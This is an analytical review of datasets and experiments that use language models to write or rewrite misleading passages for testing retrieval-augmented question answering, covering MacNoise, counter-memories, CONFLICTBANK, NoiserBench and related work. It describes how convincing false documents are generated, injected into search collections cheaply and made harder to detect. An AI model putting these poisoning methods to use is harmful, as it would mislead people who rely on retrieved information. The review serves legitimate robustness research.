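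**Additional context** replaces the answer and adds sentences to back up the change. In a passage about the actor Joe Spano, GPT-4 changed his name to "Michael Thomas Grant", including in the title, but kept Spano's birth date, theatre career and role as Tobias Fornell. It also added appearances in *The Good Wife* and *Blue Bloods* and a talent for singing. These additions make Grant look like a real person with a career, though they aren't evidence that he played Tobias.

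The rule-made version is barely misleading. The program searched for the exact answer, "Joseph Peter Spano", and found it once. It left unchanged the title "Joe Spano" and every later mention of "Spano", including the sentence that says he is best known as Tobias Fornell on *NCIS*. The passage now opens with Jaeden Lieberher's name but still gives the right answer. A model that replied "Joe Spano" would be right, although exact match would mark it wrong if the dataset listed only the full name.

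**Entity replacement with context match** changes only the answer, replacing it with one that suits the surrounding text. The rule-made passage places Mid Glamorgan, a former county in Wales, in Lake Erie, whereas GPT-4 chose "South Point Island", which sounds like a place one might find there. GPT-4 again went beyond the definition by rewording the sentences about polar bears and shipping routes. It left the coordinates unchanged, so they still point to the real place, Middle Island.

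The boundaries between the types appear loose. The Victoria's Secret passage has new supporting sentences, so it could also be classed as additional context, and the Canadian passage is reworded enough to be classed as local revision. Someone else sorting the same passages could easily get different proportions.

### Comparison with the edits in the earlier attack study

Pan and colleagues also sorted their fakes into types after making them. Their six types describe what changes in the meaning of a sentence, such as an entity, a verb or the order of two things, whereas the MacNoise types mostly describe how much of the passage changes. The Victoria's Secret rewrite is a local revision in the MacNoise scheme. In Pan and colleagues' scheme it is a consecutive replacement, because several linked edits keep the story coherent.

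In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, a version of the attack study, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) observed that people were better than BART-FG at consecutive replacements. People also often rephrased a whole sentence to reverse its meaning, which BART-FG rarely did. The researchers attributed this difference to the reading comprehension such rephrasing requires. GPT-4 later handled both kinds of edit without special training.

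MacNoise is also narrower in the kinds of changes it makes. Several of Pan and colleagues' edit types leave every name unchanged, whereas all four published MacNoise examples replace one name or date with another. Hong and colleagues had criticised substitution for never negating an answer or offering several, and their prompt suggested negation, yet neither appears among the types they found. This is probably because the selected questions all have a name, date, number or place as their gold answer, and the new passage has to answer the question, so the obvious solution is to substitute another answer of the same kind. MacNoise mainly adds variety in the surrounding text.

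### The audit

The sample that Hong and colleagues sorted covered 64 questions from the Natural Questions evaluation set, with 320 passages. Of these, 146 contained an answer that the two methods could alter. The paper gives this as 44.24% of the total, but 146 out of 320 is 45.6%. (The printed figure would be right for 330 passages, so it is probably a slip in the arithmetic.) The shares of the four types convert neatly into whole passages that add up to 146:

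| Noise type | Share | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Local revision | 45.2% | 66 |
| Entity replacement with context match | 24.0% | 35 |
| Global revision | 21.9% | 32 |
| Additional context | 8.9% | 13 |

More than two thirds of the rewrites therefore keep most of the original passage. Thirteen passages is a very small sample for learning about additional context. Even if the sorting was perfect, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 15% because of sampling error.

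The audit also compared the rewritten passages with their rule-made twins:

| Measure | Entity substitution | MacNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Context mismatch | 27.5% | 0% |
| Question still answerable | 100% | 100% |
| Average length | 106 | 123 |
| Supports a different answer | 100% | 91.8% |

The drop in context mismatch is the strongest result. If the percentages refer to the same 146 passages, about 40 of the rule-made versions contained a mismatch and none of GPT-4's did. Zero cases in a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, which would still be a large improvement. Even with rule-based substitution, nearly three quarters of the passages had no mismatch that the auditors noticed. The auditors apparently did not apply a very strict standard. The Bills passage has a title about 1995 above a text about 2020, and if it was in the sample, they did not mark it as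 a mismatch.

Length is less well controlled, as GPT-4's passages averaged 16% longer despite the rule. This is presumably measured in words, since the retriever's passages are 100 words long. Hong and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra sentences in the additional-context passages, but these are too rare to account for it. Thirteen of the 146 passages could raise the average by 17 words only if each was about 190 words longer than its counterpart, and the Spano rewrite has only about 155 words. The other types must have grown as well, as the Victoria's Secret passage did. A trained discriminator might therefore still be able to use length to identify the rewrites.

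The last measure, headed "Counterfactuality" in the table and called the answer validity rate in the text, counts against MacNoise. It seems to be the share of altered passages that support something other than the gold answer. If so, GPT-4 failed with 12 of its 146 passages, and allowing for sampling error, its true success rate is between about 86% and 95%. If the failure rate is the same across the evaluation set, around 37 of the 453 passages labelled false at the highest perturbation rate aren't misleading. The test then has slightly fewer misleading passages than its stated rate implies, and a classifier is penalized for correctly not flagging the 37 or so that are mislabelled.

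The perfect score for entity substitution may be misleading. Longpre and colleagues' graders found the substitute to be the answer in only 82% of corpus-substituted passages, and the passage in the Spano example still supports Spano. Hong and colleagues may have checked only that the program had replaced the answer string, which it does by design. If so, the gap between 100% and 91.8% reflects different standards.

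They describe the procedure only as "manual analysis" and don't report how many people examined the passages or how often those people agreed. This may not matter much for the share of context mismatches, since a surname that doesn't match is easy to see. But a measure of agreement would have been useful for the noise types, which have loose boundaries. The audit also covers only GPT-4's passages for Natural Questions, not the TriviaQA half or the GPT-3.5-turbo passages used to train the discriminator.

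### A misleading passage that is true

A more serious problem with the Buffalo Bills rewrite is that its main claim is correct. According to the league's report, *Buffalo Bills clinch AFC East title for first time since 1995* (2020), the team secured the division with a 48–19 win over the Denver Broncos. The rest of GPT-4's account also matches the record. The Bills finished 13–3, up from 10–6 the year before, beat the Indianapolis Colts and the Baltimore Ravens in the playoffs, and lost to Kansas City.

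The body of the text contains one clear error, the claim that the Bills reached the playoffs "for the seventh time in eight seasons". GPT-4 copied that phrase unchanged from the passage about 1995. It was the third time in four seasons, according to the league's report.

The gold answer, 1995, was right when the passages were collected. *The Powerless Noise* (2026), which tests models on the same set of questions, dates its copy of Wikipedia to 20 December 2018, and the Bills won the 2020 title on 19 December 2020. The answer in Natural Questions stayed the same, so by the time GPT-4 came out, the "false" passage was more up to date than the gold document.

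The rewrite was not fully up to date either. It describes 2020 as the last time "to date" that the Bills had won their division, but they won it again the next season, as the league reported in *Bills clinch back-to-back AFC East division titles*. Their 2024 title, reported in *Bills clinch AFC East with victory over 49ers*, was their fifth in a row. They finished second in 2025, so a model that answers "2024" today is right, but its answer matches neither the gold document nor the misleading one.

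The prompt makes this kind of accident likely. It requires the new answer to differ from the gold answer but not to be false, and no later step checks whether it is false. When the gold answer is out of date, the current answer is different, plausible and one the model has already learned. Hong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 had updated the passage and praise the result as "a more contemporary account", but they do not discuss how the update affects the label.

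The damage depends on how an experiment uses the passage. Hong and colleagues' own tests count "1995" as correct and "2020" as a failure, so a model that sensibly preferred the more recent of two accurate documents would lose a point. If the model had learned about the 2020 season in training, the passage would match what it had learned, and the supposed knowledge conflict would be between the model and the gold document. Similarly, a system that treats a discriminator's "altered" label as meaning "false" will discard good information, because the label only records who wrote the text. The flaw is harmless in the steering experiments of *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, where the model only has to give the answer that the document supports, which here is 2020.

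GPT-4's knowledge of the world lets it write coherent passages, but also lets it write true ones when they are meant to mislead. Entity substitution is much less exposed to this problem, because a randomly drawn name or date will match the current truth only by luck. Readers are also unlikely to believe a substituted date that has a football team winning its division between 1652 and 1674.

One example out of four is too few to estimate a rate for the whole dataset, but outdated gold answers are common enough to matter. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) identified questions whose answers can change over time and searched the web for the current answers. As of July 2025, the gold answer was out of date for 24% of such questions in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA. The eight models they tested gave current answers that the benchmark marked wrong on 9.5% to 24%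 of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions. These figures are approximate because the search step found the right answer only about 90% of the time. They also cover only time-sensitive questions, so the share of all questions affected is smaller. For a MacNoise passage to be true, GPT-4 must also have chosen the current answer over all the false ones available.

Many MacNoise questions have answers that will not change, so their labels will stay correct. For example, one item asks who wrote *Dreams from My Father*, and the rewritten passage credits Joe Biden instead of Barack Obama. The labels most at risk of becoming wrong are those for questions with words like "last", "current" or "most". A researcher could remove these questions or tie them to a date before using the dataset.

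*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) later found faulty labels in this kind of data. It combined 410 items from MacNoise with items from three other datasets to test whether a language model can tell when documents disagree about a claim. The researchers then examined 50 cases in which the model's verdict on a document differed from the label. The label was wrong in 28 of them, some because the answer had gone out of date. The paper does not report how many of the 28 came from MacNoise, so the result cannot be used as an error rate for that dataset. But when a strong model disagrees with one of these labels, the model is right about half the time.

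## Having a language model write the misleading passage from scratch

The MacNoise passages began as real ones, but a language model can also write a misleading passage from scratch if a researcher gives it a wrong answer to support. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this method to study what a model does when a document contradicts its memory. They built each passage to contradict an answer the tested model had already given, and called it a counter-memory.

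### From a model's own answer to a counter-memory

The questions came from PopQA, which has 14,267 questions built from facts in Wikidata, and StrategyQA, which has 2,290 true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. One PopQA question asks who composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*. Xie and colleagues handled it like this:

1. They asked the tested model, here ChatGPT, for an answer and its reasons, without giving it any documents. It named Antonio Vivaldi and described a Baroque composer whose opera opened in Venice in 1714. If a model declined to answer, they dropped the question.
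2. They replaced "Antonio Vivaldi" with another composer from the dataset, Yasunori Mitsuda, who writes music for video games. For true-or-false questions, they reversed the verdict.
3. They gave ChatGPT the claim that Mitsuda composed the opera and asked for a short piece of evidence, which it could make up but which had to be "as realistic as possible".
4. They checked both passages with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another. They kept the question only if the Vivaldi passage supported Vivaldi and the Mitsuda passage supported Mitsuda. On 200 examples that they also judged by hand, the classifier was right 99% of the time.
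5. They showed the tested model its own passage about Vivaldi and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they took the original belief to be unstable and dropped the question.

ChatGPT's passage explains how a game composer came to write an Italian opera. In it, the director Davide Livermore approaches Mitsuda, who spends several months studying the form, and the work opens at La Scala in Milan in 2019. Swapping the names in the Vivaldi passage would instead have placed Mitsuda in the Baroque period.

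The stability check removed 4.7% of ChatGPT's remaining PopQA questions and 16.6% of those for Vicuna-33B, an open model. Some answers probably changed because the supporting passage was poor, rather than because the model held the original answer weakly. For example, ChatGPT named Trudie Styler when asked who Eliot Sumner's mother was, but when given the supporting text it had written, it replied that the information didn't mention Sumner's mother.

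The number of PopQA questions left after each stage varied widely between models:

| Stage | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 14,267 | 14,267 | 14,267 |
| Model gave a usable answer | 12,435 | 14,194 | 14,219 |
| Its own passage supported the answer | 9,359 | 11,776 | 9,177 |
| Its answer stayed the same | 8,920 | 11,437 | 7,624 |
| The counter-memory supported the counter-answer | 7,949 | 9,544 | 3,787 |

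The last check removed half of Vicuna-33B's remaining questions but only 11% of ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT wrote the counter-memories for both. Each model therefore has a different test set, which makes it risky to compare their scores. Researchers also have to rerun the whole pipeline to test a new model.

### What a counter-memory can get wrong

A counter-memory contradicts the model's own answer, which may be wrong. When Xie and colleagues asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, the model named Martin Ransohoff. The right answer is Otto Preminger, so the pipeline used him as the counter-answer and generated a passage supporting the truth. The same happens with every PopQA question that a model gets wrong. ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly, so before filtering, about half of its counter-memories supported the right answer. For Llama2-7B, a smaller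 open model, the share was about three quarters. A model that follows a counter-memory may therefore be correcting a mistake, and only the passages that contradict a correct answer are misleading documents.

The entailment check is also incomplete, because it establishes that a passage supports the new answer but not that it rules out the old one. For the question of which sport EuroBasket 1953 played, ChatGPT had to write a passage supporting cycling. It invented a newspaper report of a cycling competition held on the same day as the basketball final, which is consistent with EuroBasket being a basketball tournament. Another passage states that snow is black, then that ice crystals reflect all colours equally, "resulting in a white appearance". Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its original answer, and traced 34 to an ambiguous passage, a claim that defied common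 sense or a question that gave away its own answer.

Other passages clearly contradict the truth but are hard to believe. To support the claim that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, ChatGPT cited the French government's website and put the royal palace in Néma. The longer version concludes that "there is no doubt" about it. An encyclopedia has no reason to insist on which city is the capital, and France has no king. The problem arises because Xie and colleagues choose the counter-answer at random, as in entity substitution, and better writing can't make Néma a likely capital of France.

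### Recipes that start elsewhere

Most other recipes don't ask the tested model what it believes, so the same passages can serve for any model. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) starts from a question and a false answer. One of its questions is how effective a COVID-19 vaccine had to be, as of June 2020, to satisfy Anthony Fauci's hopes. The right answer is 70% and the false one is 50%. The researchers had GPT-3.5 produce text in four ways:

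- It wrote a background document with no false answer supplied, so that any errors were its own.
- It wrote a document from scratch in support of "50 percent".
- It changed as few details as possible in a real article so that the article supported "50 percent".
- It restated the false answer in ten different ways.

They then added the results to the collection that the system searches. A 200-word fake cost between one and four cents.

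Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from Wikidata and built a much larger dataset, *CONFLICTBANK*, with about 7.5 million pairs of a claim and a supporting passage. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the passages in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. Some claims are simply false, some carry a future date (for example, that Elon Musk is chief executive of Google in 2035), and some concern a different person with the same name. The last two kinds need not contradict the original fact, because Musk can run Tesla today and Google in 2035, and two men called Elon Musk can attend different universities. Unless the question specifies the date or the man, a model that follows such a passage hasn't clearly made a mistake.

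Three other datasets include several kinds of noise. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoiserBench, which has seven kinds. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defined four and supplied enough documents for researchers to mix the types in any proportion. Each question comes with ten gold documents, ten "distracting" ones that falsify the key fact, and seven of each other type. Magic Mushroom makes its false documents by altering real passages, as MacNoise does. *NOVA* uses Gemini-2.5-Pro to write five passages of a given type for each question and keeps the last three.

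| Recipe | Starts from | Writer of the false text | Checks on the passages | Types of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | The tested model's answer | ChatGPT | Support for the answer; stable belief | 1 |
| *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* | A question, usually with a false answer; in one setting, also a real passage | GPT-3.5 | None reported | 4 ways of producing false text |
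| Su and colleagues | Wikidata facts | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Refusals; support for the claim; contradiction of the original | 3 causes of conflict |
| Wu and colleagues | Question-answer pairs and Google results | ChatGPT | Support for the answer, with a probability of at least 0.8 | 7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real Wikipedia passages | GPT-4 | Language-model and human review of rewording; GPT-4 check that harmless passages are accurate and lack the answer | 4 |
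| *NOVA* | A question and its gold answer | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Manual quality checks | 3 |

Su and colleagues come closest to fixing the gap in the entailment check. They trained a second classifier to decide whether the new passage contradicts the original, and it was right in over 95% of the 200 cases they checked by hand. But they trained it on the data from Xie and colleagues, so it may have learned to accept pairs like the two EuroBasket passages as contradictions. They also removed passages with phrases such as "I apologize", because Llama sometimes refused to invent a false story.

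NOVA's prompt controls form most tightly. It sets the number of sentences and words to match the gold passage, and instructs the model to introduce the contradiction naturally, preferably not at the very beginning or end. The prompt's example concerns an alien in *The Simpsons* whose home planet is Rigel VII. The sample false passages give his home planet as Rigel IV, Tentacloria and Omicron Persei 8 (which is from another cartoon, *Futurama*). Each passage supports a different wrong answer, so the false documents contradict one another, as MacNoise passages about the same question can.

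### Noise that is not false

Two of NOVA's three types of noise aren't false, and neither is much of the noise in NoiserBench and Magic Mushroom. Including such documents makes a test more realistic, since a search returns many pages that are accurate but useless. It also provides a control, because if a false document and an accurate but useless one of the same length do equal damage, the falsehood isn't the cause.

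Accurate documents can also mislead. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) had a language model write passages that resemble an answer without contradicting the right one. For the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the passage says that the mathematician Jesse Douglas received the first Fields Medal. That is true, but a careless reader might answer "Jesse Douglas". The risk is greater when no document has the answer. Park and Lee told models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases, but on Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 gave a wrong answer instead 96% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 54% of the time.

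Irrelevant passages may affect a model's confidence even when it has the gold passage. In NOVA's experiments, two small models reported higher confidence when also given two irrelevant passages, and their confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. However, the prompt printed for irrelevant passages asks for passages that support the gold answer. This may be a printing mistake, but if the researchers used that prompt, higher confidence was a reasonable response to more evidence.

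Magic Mushroom measures how performance changes as noise of all four types replaces gold documents. With ten documents per question, the correctness score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.1 with no noise to 73.9 when half the documents were noisy, 44.9 when nine were, and 18.0 when all were. The decline is slow as long as several gold documents remain. Because the main test mixes the noise types at random, it can't show how much of the decline came from false documents.

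### Does some noise help?

Wu and colleagues tested the types of noise separately and reported that three of them improve accuracy. They gave models a gold document, added one type of noise, and had them choose among the right answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain". With the gold document alone, both models in the table below averaged about 86.5% across seven sets of questions. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

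| Noise added | How the researchers made it | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | ChatGPT wrote evidence for a wrong answer | −41.0 | −52.5 |
| Supportive | A search found text on the topic without the answer | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Orthographic | A program added spelling errors | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Semantic | A search found text with little relation to the question | +2.2 | +0.1 |
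| Datatype | ChatGPT inserted web links or code | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Illegal sentence | A program strung random words together | +3.3 | +1.7 |

(The seventh type, prior noise, is a false assumption in the question, such as asking who hosted the 1980 World Cup, which never took place.)

False documents did at least fourteen times as much damage as any other type. The gains are small by comparison. Wu and colleagues report a larger one, in which random words raised the average accuracy of eight models by 7.5 points on one set of questions, but most of it came from Llama2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven gained 2.4 points on average. Given the gold document without the random words, Llama2-13B scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which looks more like trouble with the test's format than with the document.

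Wu and colleagues suggest that the noise leads to clearer reasoning and tidier answers. When they compared outputs by hand, they preferred the reasoning with noise in 37 cases out of 100 and without it in 31. For answer format, the counts were 26 with noise and 23 without. These margins are too narrow to explain much.

*The Powerless Noise* examines a related claim, from *The Power of Noise* by Cuconasu and colleagues, that adding random documents can help a model answer. The researchers first repeated the original experiment and got the same pattern. With the gold document next to the question, Llama2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly with no random documents and 58.7% with fourteen. The original instructions were to answer in at most five tokens and to reply "NO-RES" if the model found no answer. Output was cut off after 15 tokens, and the prompts left out the chat format that some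 of the models had learned in training.

Results from the newer Llama3 show why these details matter. Under the original instructions, it scored only 14.6% with the gold document alone and 68.7% with twelve random documents added. In nearly three quarters of its outputs, it wrote a blank line to be filled in and part of the instructions instead of an answer. The random documents can't have contained any information about the answer, but they seem to have made this error less common.

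The researchers then used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the restrictions on the answer:

| Model | Gold document alone | With 14 random documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama3 | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.1% | 86.8% |

All five models did slightly worse with the random documents. Qwen2.5 still gained about two points under another wording of the instructions, but the large gains came from a faulty baseline. The replication doesn't directly refute NoiserBench, because it used whole random documents rather than strings of random words and its models wrote their own answers. Given its results, though, Llama2-13B's near-chance score is a good reason to doubt the larger average.

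### Rewriting compared with writing from scratch

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* offers a direct comparison, because GPT-3.5 both wrote and rewrote documents for the same questions and false answers. The researchers used 1,500 questions from Natural Questions and 1,534 about COVID-19 news. They added one fake document per question to collections of 21 million and 3.3 million passages, and searched them with the trained retriever described earlier. The scores are exact match:

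| Reader and questions | Clean collection | Written from scratch | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, Natural Questions | 49.7 | 42.3 | 42.8 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 37.1 | 30.1 | 27.3 |
| FiD, COVID-19 news | 23.6 | 15.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3.5, COVID-19 news | 20.5 | 13.8 | 15.4 |

Neither rewriting nor writing from scratch did more damage in every test, and length may explain much of the pattern. The system cut each fake into 100-word passages. For Natural Questions, the rewritten fakes made about 2,300 passages and those written from scratch about 1,700. For the news questions, the figures were 2,700 and 3,900. The researchers also ran all four tests with BM25, the word-matching search. In seven of the eight comparisons, the longer kind of fake did more damage, perhaps because it gave the search more passages to find.

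Length can also matter after the search. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage for each answer, it chose the counter-answer 56.7% of the time, but only 18.8% when they cut the passage supporting it down to a bare claim. NOVA controls length, which is easier when a model writes from scratch because it has no original details to preserve. A rewriter has to fit its changes around the existing text, and the MacNoise passages grew longer despite their length rule.

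Rewriting has the advantage of staying close to a real source. The original passage supplies most of the facts and the style, and a search has already returned it for the question. A passage written from scratch contains only what the model invents or remembers, and a search might not find it. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the passages directly to the model. But writing from scratch doesn't require a suitable existing passage, so a model can do it for any claim, including the yes-or-no claims of StrategyQA that have no name to replace.

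Basing a fake on a real passage also makes it harder to spot. In the misinformation study, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish GPT-3.5's text from human text, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. It scored 99.7 on passages written from scratch and 91.4 on rewritten ones. When they trained it on a different collection of GPT text, the scores fell to 64.8 and 50.7. A classifier trained on the same kind of fake can therefore recognise nearly all the passages written from scratch without checking any facts. The machine's style gives it the same kind of shortcut as the mismatched names in entity substitution.

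A researcher can reduce this problem by having a machine write the true passages as well. Xie and colleagues had a language model write the passages on both sides, so machine-like prose doesn't distinguish the counter-memory. For Magic Mushroom, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the gold documents by replacing some words with synonyms and changing the sentence structure, but the reworded documents are no longer the ones a search would return.

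## Experiments that ask the same questions with both kinds of misleading document

Two studies gave language models the same questions with name-swapped passages and with passages that another language model had written or rewritten. In both, the machine-written passages misled prompted models more than the name-swapped ones did. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show how a current system would do. The comparisons are still the most direct evidence on how much the method of alteration matters.

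### The MacNoise comparison

Hong and colleagues used 256 questions from Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages each. About 48% of the 1,280 passages were eligible for alteration, and they altered each eligible passage with a probability of 30%, 50% or 75%. This produced 191, 312 and 453 misleading documents, or 14.9%, 24.4% and 35.4% of all passages, for nominal perturbation rates of 15%, 25% and 35%.

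GPT-3.5 answered each question five times, with a different worked example in the prompt each time, and the researchers took the answer with the highest combined probability. The exact-match scores were:

| Reader | Alteration | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Entity substitution | 50.4 | 40.2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | MacNoise | 50.4 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| FiD | Entity substitution | 62.5 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 28.1 |
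| FiD | MacNoise | 62.5 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 28.5 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that MacNoise is the harder test, and cite GPT-3.5's fall to 16.0 as evidence. They don't discuss FiD's similar scores with the two kinds of document. Averaged over the three rates, GPT-3.5 scored 31.4 with substituted passages and 22.8 with MacNoise, while FiD scored 38.1 and 39.5.

The sample is small enough for chance to affect the scores. A score near 30 has a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points. If the two runs had used separate samples of questions, the margin on the difference between GPT-3.5's scores would be 7 to 8 points. The gap at the 15% rate is 11.7 points, or 30 questions, well outside that margin. The gaps at 25% and 35% are 7.4 and 6.6 points, just inside it. Because both runs used the same questions, the true margins are probably narrower, but calculating them would require question-by-question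 results.

FiD's largest gap, 6.3 points at the 15% rate, is in the opposite direction and could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues also tested substitution, but not MacNoise, on 1,830 other questions. On those, FiD scored 47.7 at the 15% rate and 40.0 at 25%, close to its MacNoise scores on the small sample. The researchers trained their FiD readers on 50 passages per question for the substitution experiments and 20 for MacNoise, so the two FiD rows may come from different readers, although both start at 62.5.

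### Conflict and lost evidence

Altering a gold document adds a false answer and removes a source of the right one, and the removal alone could lower a reader's score. Hong and colleagues write that scores fell "even when the gold documents are provided", but neither their paper nor the instructions for their code describe a rule that keeps a gold document intact for each question. The instructions use fixed sets of altered passages.

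Without such a rule, many questions lose all their gold documents. If each passage containing the answer has a 75% chance of alteration, a question with one such passage loses it 75% of the time, a question with two loses both 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and a question with five loses all five 24% of the time.

The sample averages 2.4 eligible passages per question. If every question has at least one, as in the larger test set, this average implies that between about 50% and 57% of questions should have no intact gold document at the 35% rate.

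These limits make it possible to estimate what lost evidence would cost by itself. Suppose that altered passages did no harm except by ceasing to support the right answer. A reader would then keep its original score, *S*<sub>0</sub>, on questions that still had a gold document, and fall to its score without any passages, *S*<sub>none</sub>, on the rest. If *u* is the share of questions with no gold document left, the expected loss is

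$$u \times (S_0 - S_{none})$$

Without passages, GPT-3.5 scored 32.0 and FiD 12.1, so the difference in brackets is 18.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 50.4 for FiD. The table compares the expected losses with the actual ones, in points:

| Rate | No gold document left | GPT-3.5: expected | GPT-3.5: substitution / MacNoise | FiD: expected | FiD: substitution / MacNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6–20% | 1–4 | 10 / 22 | 3–10 | 18 / 12 |
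| 25% | 19–34% | 3–6 | 19 / 27 | 10–17 | 21 / 23 |
| 35% | 50–57% | 9–10 | 28 / 34 | 25–29 | 34 / 34 |

The estimates are rough because questions with several gold documents may be easier than the others, and a reader may do worse with one gold document than with three. But the two readers differ so much that the pattern should hold despite these errors. At the highest rate, lost evidence could account for most of FiD's decline but only about a third of GPT-3.5's. Both methods remove the same gold documents, so the kind of falsehood could have little effect on FiD's score. GPT-3.5 could have answered many of the questions from memory, but the false passages led it away from the correct answers.

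GPT-3.5 sometimes scored lower with search than without it (32.0). With substituted passages, its score fell clearly below 32.0 only at the 35% rate. With MacNoise, it was already down to 28.5 at the 15% rate, although that difference is within the margin of error.

The TriviaQA half of MacNoise shows the effect of conflict more clearly, because more passages contain the answer and GPT-3.5 knows more of the answers. GPT-3.5 scored 71.9 with unaltered passages and 60.9, 53.5 and 43.0 as the share of altered passages rose, all below the 64.1 it scored with no passages. At the highest rate, the researchers altered 453 of about 865 eligible passages, or 52%, so only about 11% to 24% of questions should have lost all their gold documents. By the same calculation, lost evidence would have lowered GPT-3.5's score by at most two points, but the score fell by 29. FiD's score fell by 26 points, and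 lost evidence could account for 6 to 14 of them.

### Models that resist swapped names and follow written passages

Xie and colleagues avoided the problem of lost evidence by giving the model only passages that contradicted its own answer. The model had to choose between its original answer, the counter-answer and "Uncertain". One version of the test used the model's own supporting passage, with the answer replaced by a random name of the same type. The other used a counter-memory written by ChatGPT.

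When names in a document were swapped, the models often kept their original answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. For example, when a passage described London as the capital of the United States and the home of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The larger Llama2 and Vicuna models kept their answers more often than the smaller ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent text. Larger models may also have learned the original facts more strongly.

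With counter-memories, the same models usually switched answers. When the only evidence was two passages contradicting the original answer, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. In a pilot study of 1,000 cases, counter-memories written by GPT-4 were no more persuasive than those written by ChatGPT.

The prompt for these tests told the models to use the given information "and your knowledge". A model that answered that the capital was Washington was therefore following the instructions, so the paper's word for this behaviour, "stubborn", is a little unfair. The contrast between the two kinds of passage still holds because the same instruction applied to both.

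The swapped passages were also an extreme case, because each was the model's own passage about the original fact with only the name changed. Every other detail still matched what the model had memorized. A counter-memory, by contrast, has new details that support the new answer. MacNoise is a fairer comparison in this respect, because both versions start from the same Wikipedia passage, which the reader model did not write.

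### Evidence on both sides

A search usually returns some passages that agree with the model's memory as well as some that don't. Xie and colleagues varied the balance on the PopQA questions. The table shows memorization ratios, in percent:

| Passages for and against the original answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
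| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2 | 91.0 | 83.7 |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8 | 99.8 | 91.7 |

The models tended to give the answer that most of the passages supported, but GPT-4 kept its original answer about half the time even when the passages against it outnumbered those for it two to one. A single supporting passage made GPT-4 much harder to mislead.

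Xie and colleagues call this strong confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with existing beliefs. That description fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. With one passage on each side, a model with no preference would score 50%, so ChatGPT's 43.0% shows a slight preference for the counter-answer. With two passages on each side, all eight models favoured their original answers. Some of the additional passages came from Wikipedia, so the increase may reflect the quality of the evidence as well as its quantity. GPT-4's preference was strongest for questions about the most popular subjects, where its ratio reached about 80%.

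The order of the passages had a large effect on some models. With one passage on each side, Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its original answer came first and 82.8% when it came second. PaLM2's ratio rose from 38.6% to 72.2% with the same change. ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first, and GPT-4 hardly changed. Reversing two passages affected Llama2-7B more than the choice between substitution and MacNoise affected GPT-3.5, so a comparison of document types has to control for order. Xie and colleagues randomised the order in their other tests with passages on both sides.

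### How this fits the finding that readers ignore documents

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that T5 often gave a memorized answer when the passage contradicted it. Xie and colleagues present their result as contradicting that finding, but the two are compatible once we account for both the reader's training and the kind of document.

Training on single passages rewarded T5 for memorizing answers, whereas training on many passages rewarded FiD for copying them. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, 96.6% of FiD's answers to Natural Questions were strings that appeared in the passages. FiD rarely gave a memorized answer even when the replacement names made no sense, so incoherent text is not enough to make a reader model rely on memory.

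Prompted models such as ChatGPT had not been trained to copy answers from retrieved passages, and they had already learned many of the answers. They could therefore reject a passage that didn't fit what they had learned. This would also explain the MacNoise results, since better-written falsehoods make little difference to a reader that copies names from passages but remove some of the clues that a more knowledgeable reader could use.

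### Coherence, length and repetition

Xie and colleagues attribute the success of their counter-memories to coherence. But a counter-memory differs from a name-swapped passage in other ways, such as how directly it supports the answer, and their experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of coherence.

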